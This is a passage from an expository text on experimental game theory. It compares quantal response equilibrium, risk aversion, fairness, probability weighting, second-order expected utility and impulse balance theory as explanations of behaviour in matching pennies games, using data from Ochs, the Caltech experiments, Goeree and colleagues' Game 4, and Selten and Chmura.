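| 0 | 50% | 10% |

The own-payoff effect disappears when players choose at random, because they don't respond to payoffs, and when they never make mistakes, because they end up at the Nash equilibrium. At noise levels in between, Up can be played far more than 50% of the time, even though each player correctly anticipates how often the other chooses each action.

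### How one player's errors change the other's incentives

The players' exact best responses can be drawn on a graph with the probability of Right on the horizontal axis and the probability of Up on the vertical axis. When X = 4, Row's best response is Up if the probability of Right is below 80% and Down if it is above. Row's curve therefore runs along the top of the graph, drops vertically at 80%, and continues along the bottom. Column's curve runs up the left edge to 50%, crosses horizontally to the right edge, and continues up. The curves cross at 80% Right and 50% Up. Raising X to 9 moves Row's vertical drop to 90%. Column's curve is horizontal there, so the crossing point moves right and Up stays at 50%.

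Noise rounds off both steps. Column's line now slopes upward, because a noisy Column player won't choose Right 80% or 90% of the time unless Right pays noticeably more than Left. That requires Up to be more common than Down. When X rises, Row's curve shifts to the right and now meets Column's curve at a higher point. Goeree and colleagues compare this to supply and demand, where an increase in demand raises the price only if the supply curve slopes upward.

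Column's errors matter more for the own-payoff effect. Without errors, Column would choose Left just often enough to make Row indifferent. A noisy Column chooses Left more often than that, which gives Row more chances at the large prize. Up is then Row's best response, and even a noisy Row will choose it more than half the time. Row's frequent choice of Up lowers Column's expected payoff from Left, which limits how often Column chooses it. The theory thus treats Row's attraction to the prize as a reasonable response to Column's mistakes.

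This is different from calculating a Nash equilibrium and adding random errors to it afterwards. Mixing random choices into the equilibrium for X = 9 would raise Left above 10% but leave Up at 50%.

### A weaker pull than predicted

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit form to Ochs's data in blocks of rounds. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy 2016) reproduced their estimates for X = 4. Because the two roles had different exchange rates, Row's prizes in this calculation are about 1.11 and 0.28 cents at 1982 prices, and Column's is 1.11.

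| Rounds | Observed Up | Fitted Up | Observed Left | Fitted Left | Estimated μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | Nearly 0 |

The fit is excellent in the third block, but in the first two the theory overpredicts Up. In the first block, Up earned an average of 0.41 cents and Down 0.18, yet Row players chose Up only 53% of the time. For Column, Right earned 0.59 and Left 0.53, a difference about a quarter as large, and Column players chose Right 63% of the time. Matching both responses exactly in the logit equations requires a μ of about 2.1 for Row and 0.11 for Column. The best single μ still overpredicts how strongly Row responds to the payoff difference.

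The estimate for the last four rounds could be misread as showing that players had stopped making mistakes. Row players chose Up less than half the time although it paid more. No value of μ can reproduce this, so the procedure returned the Nash equilibrium, the closest point available. Estimates are also unstable in small samples. When Turocy simulated samples of 50 plays with a true 1/μ of 1.5, the estimates of 1/μ ranged from 0 to 5.2.

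The Caltech data show the same problem more clearly. Column players chose Left 23% of the time in Game A, and matching that requires a μ of a little over 6 cents. Logit equilibrium then predicts Up 88% of the time, but Row players chose it 64% of the time. Lowering μ to 2 cents reduces the prediction for Up to 70%, but also reduces the prediction for Left to 12%. Column players seem to have chosen Left too often for the model to explain, given how little Row players took advantage of it.

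Goeree and colleagues suspect that Row players undervalued the large prize because they were risk averse, so that 90 cents was worth less than nine times as much to them as 10 cents. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber instead let the noise parameter differ between players. Both changes improve the fit, and these games alone give little reason to prefer either.

In the one-shot games the logit form fails in the opposite direction. To match the observed choices, Row's μ has to be about 3.5 cents in the 320-cent game and 2 cents in the 44-cent game, while Column's has to be 22 and 24 cents. This means Row players responded sharply to small differences in average payoff. They had no experience of how Column players behave, so they may have held mistaken beliefs about Column's choices that made the differences seem much larger.

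### Can the theory fit anything?

A good fit may mean very little if the researcher can choose the noise to suit the data. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the shocks need only average zero, any pattern of choices in any single game can be reproduced by a quantal response equilibrium, as long as every action has a positive probability. Requiring the shocks to a player's different actions to be independent does not change this result, nor does requiring them to be identically distributed. It fails only when the researcher imposes enough such conditions together.

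*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple example. One action pays 1 and another pays 2, and we want a theory in which the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. We can get this by assuming that the player evaluates the better action correctly but misjudges the worse one by +2 with probability 90% and by −18 with probability 10%. These errors average zero, but nine times out of ten the worse action seems to pay 3, so the player chooses it. This account of the player's mistakes is implausible, but the general definition of quantal response equilibrium allows it.

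Haile and colleagues argued that the theory's success in a single game is informative only if the assumptions about noise exclude some outcomes. They did not claim to have refuted the theory. The usual logit form with one μ excludes a great deal in Ochs's games, where the outcomes it allows lie on a curve. It excludes less in a symmetric game with one parameter and one frequency to explain. In the 9-8-7 stag hunt, some value of μ fits any frequency of Stag below 50% or above 87.5%. A researcher who found a perfect fit to 30% Stag would therefore learn hardly anything about how people make mistakes.

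The reply of Goeree and colleagues was to restrict how players respond, without committing to the logit form. In a *regular* quantal response equilibrium, four conditions hold:

1. Every action has a positive probability.
2. Small changes in expected payoffs never cause jumps in behaviour.
3. Raising the expected payoff of one action, with the others fixed, makes the player choose it more often.
4. An action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

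The fourth condition rules out a player who usually picks the worse action. It also leaves only a small set of possible outcomes in matching pennies. In Ochs's game with X = 4, if Column chose Left less than 20% of the time, Down would pay more than Up, so Row would choose Down more often than Up. But Left would then pay more than Right, so Column would choose Left more than half the time, a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a frequency of Left above 50%. In the remaining outcomes, Left is between 20% and 50% and Up is at least 50%, which covers 15% of all possible combinations of frequencies. This share rises with X but never reaches 25%.

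The average results of all four Caltech games fall inside the corresponding areas, as do the results of both asymmetric one-shot games. Of the 16 Caltech sessions, only the Game D session in which Row players chose Up 46% of the time falls outside. That is a respectable record for a theory that excludes at least three quarters of the possibilities. Goeree and colleagues proved for a game of this type that the logit form can reach any point inside the area if each player has a separate noise parameter μ. A perfect fit with two parameters therefore adds no evidence beyond the fact that the data lie in the area.

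The four conditions also imply an own-payoff effect, in which Row chooses Up more often when X rises. Suppose Row didn't. Column would then have no reason to choose Left less often, so Up would offer a larger prize with at least as good a chance of winning it. Up's expected payoff would rise compared with Down's, and Row would choose Up more often, which contradicts the assumption. Column responds to the increase in Up by choosing Left less often. The argument doesn't determine the size of the effect, which the logit form has trouble with.

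### Testing the theory across games

The argument about X assumes that players respond to expected payoffs in the same way before and after the change. Haile and colleagues recommend tests that make this kind of assumption, because a researcher who can't choose new noise for every game can't fit every possible pattern of data. With two actions, the test is that an action's frequency must not fall when its expected advantage increases from one game to the next.

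The Caltech games appear to contradict the prediction that players choose an action more often when its payoff advantage is larger. Given what Column players did, Up paid about 13 cents more than Down in Game A and 62 cents more in Game C, yet Row players chose Up slightly less often in Game C (59%) than in Game A (64%). The drop may be due to chance, but a much larger advantage should have produced a visible increase. The noise might instead grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues note that people are unlikely to make a 25-cent error in a decision about pennies, but would often make one in a decision about hundreds of dollars.

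They discuss an alternative to the logit form, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the odds of choosing one action over another equal the ratio of their expected payoffs raised to the power 1/μ. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by four then leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. With μ = 1, this rule predicts 75% Up and 25% Left in Games A, B and C, and 67% Up and 33% Left in Game D. The predictions for Left are very close to what Column players did, but those for Up are still about 11 to 16 percentage points too high. A different treatment of the stakes therefore reduces the excess pull of the large prize but does not remove it.

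Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a formal test for games with any number of actions. The test compares two games by multiplying the change in each action's expected payoff by the change in that action's probability, then adding up the results. If players respond to payoffs through the same distribution of shocks in both games, the sum can't be negative. With three or more actions, similar conditions apply to longer sequences of games that return to their starting point. The test doesn't require the logit form, or even the fourth condition of regular equilibrium.

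The experiment used four games with three actions for each player, which differed only in Row's payoffs. In Nash equilibrium, Row chooses each action a third of the time in all four games. When the prize for one of Row's actions rose from 30 to 55, the share of Row players' choices going to that action rose from 38% to 44%, so the own-payoff effect also occurs outside two-by-two games. The 96 subjects, students at the University of California, Irvine, played both roles and met new partners each round.

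When Melo and colleagues combined everyone's choices, their test clearly rejected quantal response equilibrium. All the violations came from the Row role, in which payoffs changed between games. Allowing for risk aversion did not change this result. But when they tested each person separately, using that person's own choices in the other role as a stand-in for beliefs, they could reject the theory for only 29 of the 96 people at the 5% level. One explanation is that people differ in how they make mistakes, so a group can violate conditions that its members satisfy individually. Another is that 40 rounds per person are too few to detect many violations. The separate tests also check only whether each person responds sensibly to what others might do, not whether those others are in equilibrium.

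## Telling risk aversion from error: the safe and risky matching pennies game

Risk aversion would explain why Row players in Ochs's games respond to the large prize less than the logit form predicts, but so might other patterns of error. Goeree and colleagues therefore designed a matching pennies game in which the two explanations make opposite predictions. Column should take the risky choice at least half the time if players are risk neutral and make mistakes of any size, but less than half the time if both players are even mildly risk averse.

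### A safe choice for each player

Payoffs in this game, which Goeree and colleagues call Game 4, are in cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up is Row's safe choice and Left is Column's. Row does best by taking a risk when Column plays safe and playing safe when Column takes a risk. Column does best by doing the same as Row.

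Let p be the probability of Up and s the probability of Right. Row's expected payoff is 200 − 40s from Up and 370 − 360s from Down, so Up is better by 320s − 170. Column's expected payoff is 200 − 40p from Left and 370 − 360p from Right, so Right is better by 170 − 320p. Each player is indifferent when the other's probability is 170/320, so in the Nash equilibrium Up and Right each have a probability of about 53%. Each player's expected payoff in equilibrium is 178.75, while the safe choice (Up for Row, Left for Column) guarantees at least 160.

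### Why noise can't make Column cautious

Goeree and colleagues' first proposition is that if players are risk neutral, Column chooses Right at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium. They prove this by contradiction.

1. Suppose Column chooses Right less than half the time. Then 320s − 170 is below −10, so Down pays Row at least 10 cents more than Up.
2. Row makes mistakes but chooses the better action more often than the worse one, so Row chooses Up less than half the time.
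3. Then 170 − 320p is above 10, so Right pays Column at least 10 cents more than Left. Column therefore chooses Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof doesn't depend on the logit form or on the amount of noise, and the two players may differ in how often they err. It assumes only that each player chooses the better action more often than the worse one. Applying the same reasoning to Up leaves two possibilities. Either Right is between 50% and 53% and Up is at most 50%, or Right is above 53% and Up is between 50% and 53%. Together these cover 3% of all combinations of frequencies, compared with 15% in Ochs's game with X = 4. The logit form with a single μ is stricter still, with Right between 50% and 54% and Up between 49% and 53% at every level of noise.

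### What risk aversion changes

To add risk aversion, Goeree and colleagues replace each payoff x with the utility x^(1−r). A higher r also shrinks the differences between utilities, which would look like an increase in noise, so they rescale utility to make 10 cents always worth 0 and 370 cents always worth 1. Under risk neutrality, 160 cents is then worth 0.42 and 200 cents is worth 0.53. At r = 0.44, they are worth 0.57 and 0.66. More risk aversion therefore raises the utility of both safe payoffs, while the two risky payoffs stay at 0 and 1.

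Their second proposition is that more risk aversion lowers the frequency of Right in the logit equilibrium. Suppose Right did not become less frequent. Row would then face Right at least as often as before and would also value the safe payoffs more, so Row would choose Up more often. Column would value the safe payoffs more too, and Left pays more than Right when Row chooses Up. Column would therefore choose Right less often for both reasons, which contradicts the assumption.

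The proposition doesn't cover Up, because risk aversion has two opposing effects on Row. It makes Up more attractive in itself, but it also makes Column choose Left more often, and Down is the better reply to Left. The table gives both frequencies for several values of r, first without noise and then with μ = 0.15 on the rescaled utilities.

| r | Right and Up, no noise | Right, with noise | Up, with noise |
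|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.09 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.31 | 42% | 41% | 48% |
| 0.44 | 37% | 35% | 47% |

At an r of about 0.09, the two safe payoffs together are worth as much as the two risky ones. If r is higher than that for both players, the argument behind the first proposition reverses, and Right can't exceed 50% at any level of noise. The game is a sensitive test because a little risk aversion is enough to move Column's rate of choosing Right to the other side of 50%.

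Without noise, risk aversion counterintuitively makes Row choose the safe action less often. In a mixed equilibrium, Row's choice probabilities must keep Column indifferent. A risk-averse Column is reluctant to choose Right, so Row has to choose Down more often.

### What people did

Goeree and colleagues ran the game with 68 people in six sessions of ten rounds. Three sessions were at the University of Virginia, one was at Caltech, and two were with students from Pasadena City College. Column players chose Right 35% of the time, and Row players chose Up 47% of the time.

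Column players chose Left more than half the time in all six sessions, with shares ranging from 52% to 72%. If each session were equally likely to fall above or below half, the chance of all six falling above would be 1 in 64. Given what Row players did, Left earned about 181 cents on average and Right about 201, yet Column players chose Left almost two thirds of the time overall. If they were only making random errors, they should have chosen the lower-paying action no more than half the time.

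Row's choices were less striking. Row chose Up between 36% and 56% of the time across the six sessions, and more than half the time in three of them, so the average can't be distinguished from coin flipping. Choosing Up this often was also costly, because Up earned about 186 cents and Down about 244.

Risk aversion without noise predicts Column's choices approximately, but not Row's. At r = 0.44, it predicts 37% for both Right and Up, but Up was above 37% in five of the six sessions. Adding noise raises the prediction for Up to 47%. When Column chooses Right 35% of the time, a Row player with r = 0.44 finds Up and Down almost equally good, so even modest noise brings Row's choices close to an even split.

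Ochs's games show even more clearly that risk aversion isn't enough. Column can only earn 0 or 1 from either action, so the curvature of Column's utility function doesn't affect the choice between them. Column is indifferent when Row plays Up with probability one half, whatever r is. Without noise, therefore, risk aversion can't produce the own-payoff effect.

### Similar estimates from three experiments

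Goeree and colleagues then estimated r and μ separately for Ochs's games, for Game 4 and for the four Caltech games of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber.

| Data | r | Standard error | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.010 |
| Game 4 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.150 |
| Caltech games | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.042 |

Risk neutrality corresponds to r = 0, but one sentence in the 2002 working paper mistakenly gives it as r = 1 and reports that the estimates differ significantly from one. The estimates still differ significantly from risk neutrality, because all three are more than six standard errors above zero.

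An r of 0.43 implies a lot of caution, because a 90-cent prize is then worth only about 3.5 times as much as a 10-cent prize. Goeree and colleagues list similar values of 0.52 in laboratory auctions, 0.56 in timber auctions and 0.44 in a set of 37 matrix games that people played once.

The good fit to Game 4 is weak evidence on its own, because the model has two parameters and has to match only two frequencies. Beggs (2021) makes this point in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility* when refitting the data. A perfect fit to the 340 pairs of choices would have a log likelihood of −455.2, which the risk-averse model reaches. Tossing a coin for every choice would score −471.3. Beggs reports −480.4 for the risk-neutral logit form, but that can't be its best fit, because the form turns into coin tossing when μ is very large. Its best fit is about as good as coin tossing, since the first proposition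 rules out anything closer to the data.

The match between the three values of r is more impressive, but Ochs paid in lottery tickets, which are meant to make players risk neutral. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to do so. The values of r may also partly reflect something other than a dislike of risk, such as a tendency to treat 9 as less than nine times as large as 1.

The noise estimates vary widely. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subject pools and procedures are responsible, and some of the variation only reflects the units in which they measured payoffs. But Beggs also rejects the hypothesis that the risk-averse model's parameters are constant across the Caltech games, which shared a laboratory and often the same subjects. When he fitted the model to Selten and Chmura's twelve games, he estimated r at only 0.16. So the estimate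 near 0.43 may hold only for games with a large gap between the best prize and the rest.

Adding risk aversion does not always correct the predictions of quantal response equilibrium. It didn't help in the games of Melo and colleagues, where payoffs differed only moderately, so the curvature of the utility function mostly rescaled them and had little effect on how they compared across games.

### The same gamble without an opponent

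The best evidence that Game 4 measures attitudes to risk comes from a task with no other player, the lottery menu of Holt and Laury. Their Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options, and it rises from 10% in the first of ten choices to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B. Someone who chooses A six times has an r between 0.41 and 0.68. After all ten choices, a random draw determines which one is paid.

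With these stakes, 40% of subjects chose A at least six times. When Holt and Laury multiplied the real payoffs by 20, the figure rose to 62%. To keep earlier winnings from affecting these choices, they required subjects to give up their earnings from the first task to take part in the high-stakes task, and nobody declined.

Everyone who played Game 4 also completed a menu of this kind, built from the game's payoffs. The safe lottery paid 200 or 160 cents and the risky one 370 or 10. Players face the same choice in the game, except that the chance of the higher payoff is the probability that Column chooses Left, for a Row player, or that Row chooses Down, for a Column player.

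Subjects chose the safe lottery 54% of the time on average, and between 52% and 56% in every session. The most common pattern was six safe choices, made by about a third of subjects. Fitting the logit form to all 800 choices gives an r of 0.31, with a standard error of 0.03. Goeree and colleagues combined this r with the noise level from the lottery choices to predict the equilibrium of the game. The prediction was close to what people had done, but slightly overstated how often they chose Right.

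Choices in the game and the lotteries can be roughly compared without equilibrium theory. Row players chose Down 53% of the time, so choosing Right was like taking the risky lottery with a 53% chance of 370 cents. About 69% of subjects preferred the safe lottery when that chance was 50%, and about 50% did when it was 60%. Column players chose Left, the safe option, 65% of the time, which is between the two. This gave Row players a 65% chance of 370 cents if they chose Down. About half the subjects preferred the safe lottery at 60% and 17% did at 70%, while Row players chose Up, their safe option, 47% of the time. That is within the range but near the top, so Row players may have been a little more cautious with a human opponent than with a die.

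This comparison assumes that people make no mistakes and differ only in how much risk they accept. Part of what counts as noise in the model may therefore be stable differences between people. Goeree and colleagues note that such differences have much the same effect as noise. They also estimated a version of the model for Game 4 in which r varies across people, and found that r had a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.40.

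### The payoff-scale puzzle

The logit form predicts that people make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, found little support for this in the Caltech games. Behaviour hardly changed when they multiplied Column's payoffs by four (from Game A to Game B) and then Row's (from Game B to Game C), so they let the noise parameter differ between players.

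Goeree and colleagues argue that risk aversion can account for the result without such differences. With r = 0.43, quadrupling a prize multiplies its utility by only 2.2, so larger stakes reduce mistakes less than they would for a risk-neutral player. They calculate that increasing Row's payoffs from Game B to Game C has practically no effect on the equilibrium. Beggs's estimates can be used to check this explanation in all three games.

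| Game | Observed Up | Risk-neutral logit | Logit with r = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 72% | 65% |
| B | 63% | 56% | 57% |
| C | 59% | 56% | 58% |

The risk-neutral model also predicts no change between B and C, so that comparison is no reason to prefer risk aversion. The model's prediction fails between A and B, where raising Column's stakes should make Column more precise, which makes Left rarer and Up less attractive. The model predicts that Up falls by 16 percentage points, but the observed fall was about 1. Risk aversion cuts the predicted fall to 7 points, which removes roughly half the error.

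The risk-averse model does much better at predicting how often Column players chose Left. They chose it about a quarter of the time in all three games. The risk-averse model predicts 23% to 26%, and the risk-neutral model predicts 10% to 12%.

### Caring about the other player

Column's safe choice in Game 4, Left, is also generous to Row, who gets 200 or 370 cents from Left but only 160 or 10 from Right. A Column player who wants Row to do well could therefore choose Left without being risk averse. At the observed frequencies, Row earned about 217 cents on average and Column about 188, both more than the Nash equilibrium payoff of 178.75.

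Boylan and Grant, in *Incorporating fairness in generalized games of matching pennies*, found the same thing in other games of this type. Players chose strategies that gave both sides more than the Nash equilibrium would. Quantal response equilibrium explained these choices, but existing models of altruism did not.

Row's behaviour in Game 4 is hard to explain by altruism. Up is Row's safe choice, but it gives Column only 160 or 10 cents, compared with 200 or 370 after Down. At the observed frequencies, Down was much better for both players, so an altruistic Row player should have chosen it nearly all the time. Altruism also makes the equilibrium without noise fit worse. If each player counts a tenth of the other's payoff as their own, Column chooses Right 60% of the time in that equilibrium, which is further from the data than the prediction without altruism.

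A dislike of unequal payoffs is a more serious rival. Tavoni (2009), in *Incorporating Fairness Motives into the Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Quantal Response Equilibrium*, uses a standard formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player's utility is

own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead).

Only one of the two subtractions applies at a time, and β can't exceed α. Adding this to quantal response equilibrium improved its fit considerably in six of Selten and Chmura's games.

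Each player's safe choice in Game 4 also leads to more equal payoffs. The players' payoffs differ by 40 or 150 cents if Row plays Up, and by 170 or 360 if Row plays Down. They differ by 40 or 170 cents if Column plays Left, and by 150 or 360 if Column plays Right. Setting α and β both to 0.3 gives a noise-free equilibrium of 38% for both Right and Up, almost the same as risk aversion with r = 0.44. The choices in Game 4 therefore can't distinguish a dislike of inequality from a dislike of risk. The same people were about as cautious in the lottery choices, which involved nobody else's payoff, so those choices do help separate the two.

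### Distorted probabilities

Players might also weigh the chances wrongly. In prospect theory, people typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A Column player who exaggerated the chance of getting 10 cents would avoid Right even with linear utility.

Goeree and colleagues tested whether probability weighting could explain behaviour in these games, using a formula with one parameter, δ. Values below one mean that people give small probabilities too much weight, which is the usual pattern, and values above one mean that they give them too little. The formula fitted about as well as risk aversion. For Ochs's data, the log likelihood was −2075.1 with probability weighting and −2071.9 with risk aversion. But the estimate of δ was 1.32, with a standard error of 0.09, so players would have to give small probabilities too little weight. That is the opposite of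 the bias that prospect theory uses to explain people's choices elsewhere. This makes probability weighting an unconvincing explanation, though it doesn't rule out a role for it alongside risk aversion.

### Randomizing as a hedge

Beggs proposes a theory that doesn't assume players make mistakes. In *second-order expected utility*, a player is more averse to randomness that comes from the other player than to randomness they create themselves. People do sometimes treat sources of uncertainty differently. Baseball fans, for example, prefer betting on baseball to betting on chance events with similar probabilities.

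Suppose Row chooses Up with probability p. Row's average payoff is then 370 − 170p if Column chooses Left and 10 + 150p if Column chooses Right. If Column chooses Left with probability q, Row picks p to maximize

q × U(370 − 170p) + (1 − q) × U(10 + 150p),

where U is concave. Always choosing Down gives 370 or 10, while flipping a coin gives averages of 285 or 85. The coin flip works as a hedge, so Row may strictly prefer to randomize. Under ordinary expected utility, a player is at best indifferent to randomizing, because U applies to the final payoff and the player's own coin is just another source of risk.

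Since players no longer need to be indifferent between their actions, their own payoffs affect how often they choose each one. In this theory, the same curvature thus produces both the own-payoff effect and caution. With U(x) = x^(1−ε) and ε = 0.48, the theory predicts 42% Up and 63% Left in Game 4, compared with the observed 47% and 65%. Its log likelihood of −457.0 is close to that of a perfect fit, with one parameter instead of two. The estimates of ε for the other experiments are similar, at 0.43 for Ochs's two asymmetric games and 0.41 for the Caltech games.

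It also accounts for the payoff-scale puzzle better than risk aversion with noise. Multiplying either player's payoffs by any number doesn't change the theory's predictions, so it predicts 61% Up and 25% Left in Games A, B and C. Across the four Caltech games, it fits slightly better than the risk-averse logit form, and its parameter passes the constancy test that the other models fail.

The theory is harder to believe as a description of what people do. A Row player who flips a coin still receives 370, 200, 160 or 10 cents in each round, so the hedge exists only if the player thinks about average payoffs. That is plausible for someone who plans to choose Up in about half of a long series of rounds, but less so for a single choice. The theory also fits worse than plain quantal response equilibrium in the games of Selten and Chmura. In half of those games, a player can remove all risk by randomizing,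 so the theory predicts the ordinary Nash equilibrium, which people didn't play.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) later used Game 4 in a machine learning paper, *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*. Their model's players respond noisily and are averse only to the randomness in other players' play. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even with two players. They prove that, for a wide range of levels of risk aversion and noise, learning algorithms can efficiently find the risk-averse equilibrium in every game with finitely many actions. Parameters within this range reproduce average play in Game 4 to within 1%, but this is weak evidence about how people decide, because the researchers fitted the parameters to each game's data.

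### Can people be this averse to losing small amounts?

Many economists would reject an r of 0.43 for stakes of a few dollars on theoretical grounds. In 2000 Matthew Rabin considered someone who turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or win $11, whatever their wealth. If this person maximizes the expected utility of wealth, the next $11 must be worth no more to them than the last $10. The value of an extra dollar then falls by at least one eleventh with every $21 of wealth, and after another $1,000 it is about 1% of what it was. This implies, absurdly, that the person would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win any amount.

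About half of the Game 4 subjects preferred the safe lottery when the chance of the higher payoff was 60%, giving up 42 cents on average. For a person with $1,000 who cares only about total wealth, that choice requires an r of roughly 270. That person would also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $3 or win any sum, however large.

So r = 0.43 describes how people value the payoffs of one experiment, separately from everything else they own. It can't describe how they value their wealth. According to Schechter (2006), James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj made this reply to Rabin in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. They argued that his paradox affects the expected utility of wealth but not the expected utility of income. Goeree and colleagues in effect use the expected utility of income, and they warn against applying their estimates to losses or large gains.

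Using income instead of wealth concedes something to Rabin, though, because a person who judges 370 cents on its own, however rich they are, is comparing it with a reference point. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment to find which departure from the standard theory makes people turn down bets like Rabin's. They measured the probability that each subject treated as one half, and used it in the bet to cancel any distortion of probabilities. They also compared bets that subjects saw as gains and losses with bets that had the same final outcomes but a different reference point. Loss aversion was the only cause they found, and neither the curvature of utility nor probability weighting contributed.

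The worst payoff in Game 4 is 10 cents, so nobody can lose money, but players may regard 10 cents as a loss if they could have had 160 for certain. If 160 is the reference point and losses count double, Down gives Row either a gain of 210 or a loss that counts as 300, while Up gives a gain of 40 or nothing. Row is then indifferent when the probability of Right is 170/470, or 36%, and Column is indifferent when Up has that same probability. Risk aversion with r = 0.44 gives 37%. The lottery menu can't separate loss aversion from risk aversion either, because its safe option also guarantees 160.

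In Ochs's games, both of Row's actions guarantee only 0, so the reference point is 0, every other payoff is a gain, and counting losses double changes nothing. Yet Row players undervalued the large prize by about as much as in the Caltech games, where the guarantee is also 0. Loss aversion around a guaranteed payoff could account for the caution in Game 4, but something else, perhaps curvature, must explain why players undervalued the large prize.

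## Impulse balance and sampling: Selten's alternatives to best response

Players in a quantal response equilibrium make mistakes, but they compare payoffs based on how often the other side actually chooses each action. Selten and Chmura also tested three theories that assume less sophisticated players. In one, players react to payoffs they could have earned in the previous round, and in the other two, they rely on a few rounds they remember.

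### Learning from the last miss

In *learning direction theory*, players see after each round what would have paid more, and if they change their behaviour, they tend to move in that direction. Selten, Abbink and Cox (2001), in *Learning Direction Theory and the Winner's Curse*, introduce the theory with the example of an archer who misses a tree on the left and aims further right next time. Selten (2014), in *From Learning Direction Theory to Generalized Impulse Balance*, treats this learning as largely unconscious.

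Learning direction theory differs from reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that have paid well. If Down has just paid 9 and Up would have paid 10, reinforcement learning predicts that the player will be more likely to choose Down again, because 9 is a good payoff, whereas learning direction theory predicts a drift towards Up, because Up would have paid more.

Selten and Buchta (1994), in *Experimental Sealed Bid First Price Auctions with Directly Observed Bid Functions*, found this pattern in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Nine groups of three people played 50 rounds. Winners tended to lower their bids or leave them unchanged. Losers whose valuation was above the price tended to raise their bids or leave them unchanged.

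Such patterns can arise by chance, because after a very high bid even a random bid will probably be lower. In the bidding task that Selten and colleagues used, random bids would move in the predicted direction 67% of the time. The researchers therefore compared each subject's record with the same bids matched to reshuffled outcomes, and found that bids followed the theory significantly more often in the actual records than in the reshuffled ones.

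*The Archer in the Mist* (Cosma and Panaccione, 2026) reports the same tendency in a similar task with less informative feedback, though buyers often changed their offers in the opposite direction. After a seller rejected their offer, buyers raised the next one 50% of the time and lowered it 31% of the time. After an acceptance, they lowered it 52% of the time and raised it 37% of the time.

### Where the drift stops

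Learning direction theory doesn't predict how much people will change their choices or where those choices will settle. Selten and colleagues added the assumption that the pull towards a better choice, which they call an *impulse*, grows with the payoff missed. In *impulse balance theory*, behaviour settles where the expected impulses in both directions are equal.

They tested this with a task in which a buyer bids for a company without knowing its value v, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 11 to 99. The seller accepts any bid of at least v, and the company is then worth 1.5v to the buyer. An accepted bid implies that v is lower than the buyer would otherwise expect, so the best bid is only 21 or 22. But a buyer who bids this low usually sees afterwards that a higher bid would have made money.

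A bid that is too low creates an upward impulse of 0.5v, the missed profit. A bid that is too high creates a downward impulse equal to the overpayment, and any loss the buyer makes counts as a further impulse. The impulses balance at a bid of 57.0, and the average bid over 100 rounds was 54.7. With values from 21 to 99, the predicted bid was 65.2 and the average was 64.1, while the best bid was 41 or 42. With values from 1 to 99, the published prediction and the average are both 44.5, but solving the equation gives about 48.

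These averages leave out 25 of the 54 subjects, whose most common bids matched some other rule, such as never risking a loss. For the other 29, the theory explains why 100 rounds of experience did not lead them to the best bid.

### Impulse balance in a two-by-two game

In a two-by-two game, a player's probability of choosing one of the actions takes the place of the bid. Selten and Chmura calculate the *impulse balance equilibrium* as follows:

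1. Find each player's security level.
2. Leave payoffs at or below that level unchanged, and halve the surplus of every payoff above it.
3. In each cell where a player would have done better with the other action, calculate the foregone payoff from the adjusted numbers. This is the impulse towards the other action.
4. Find the probabilities at which each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

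Halving gains has the same effect as doubling losses, because only the ratio of the impulses matters. Losses get extra weight because a player who falls below the security level has two reasons to regret not choosing the other action, which would have paid more and also avoided a loss.

Selten and Chmura's Game 1 has these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

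Down guarantees Row 9 and Up guarantees nothing, so Row's security level is 9. Both of Column's actions guarantee 8. Halving the surpluses gives:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9.5, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **Down** | 9, 8.5 | 9.5, 8 |

Row receives an impulse of 9.5 towards Down after Up meets Right, and an impulse of 0.5 towards Up after Down meets Left. Column receives an impulse of 5 towards Right after Up meets Left, and one of 0.5 towards Left after Down meets Right. If p is the probability of Up and q the probability of Left, balance requires

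p(1 − q) × 9.5 = (1 − p)q × 0.5

pq × 5 = (1 − p)(1 − q) × 0.5.

Selten and Chmura (2005), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, the working paper behind their 2008 article, solve these equations using odds. Let c be Row's impulse towards Up divided by Row's impulse towards Down, here 1/19. Let d be Column's impulse towards Right divided by Column's impulse towards Left, here 10. The first equation makes the odds of Up equal to c times the odds of Left. The second makes the product of the two odds equal to 1/d. It follows that

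p = √c/(√c + √d)

q = 1/(1 + √(cd)).

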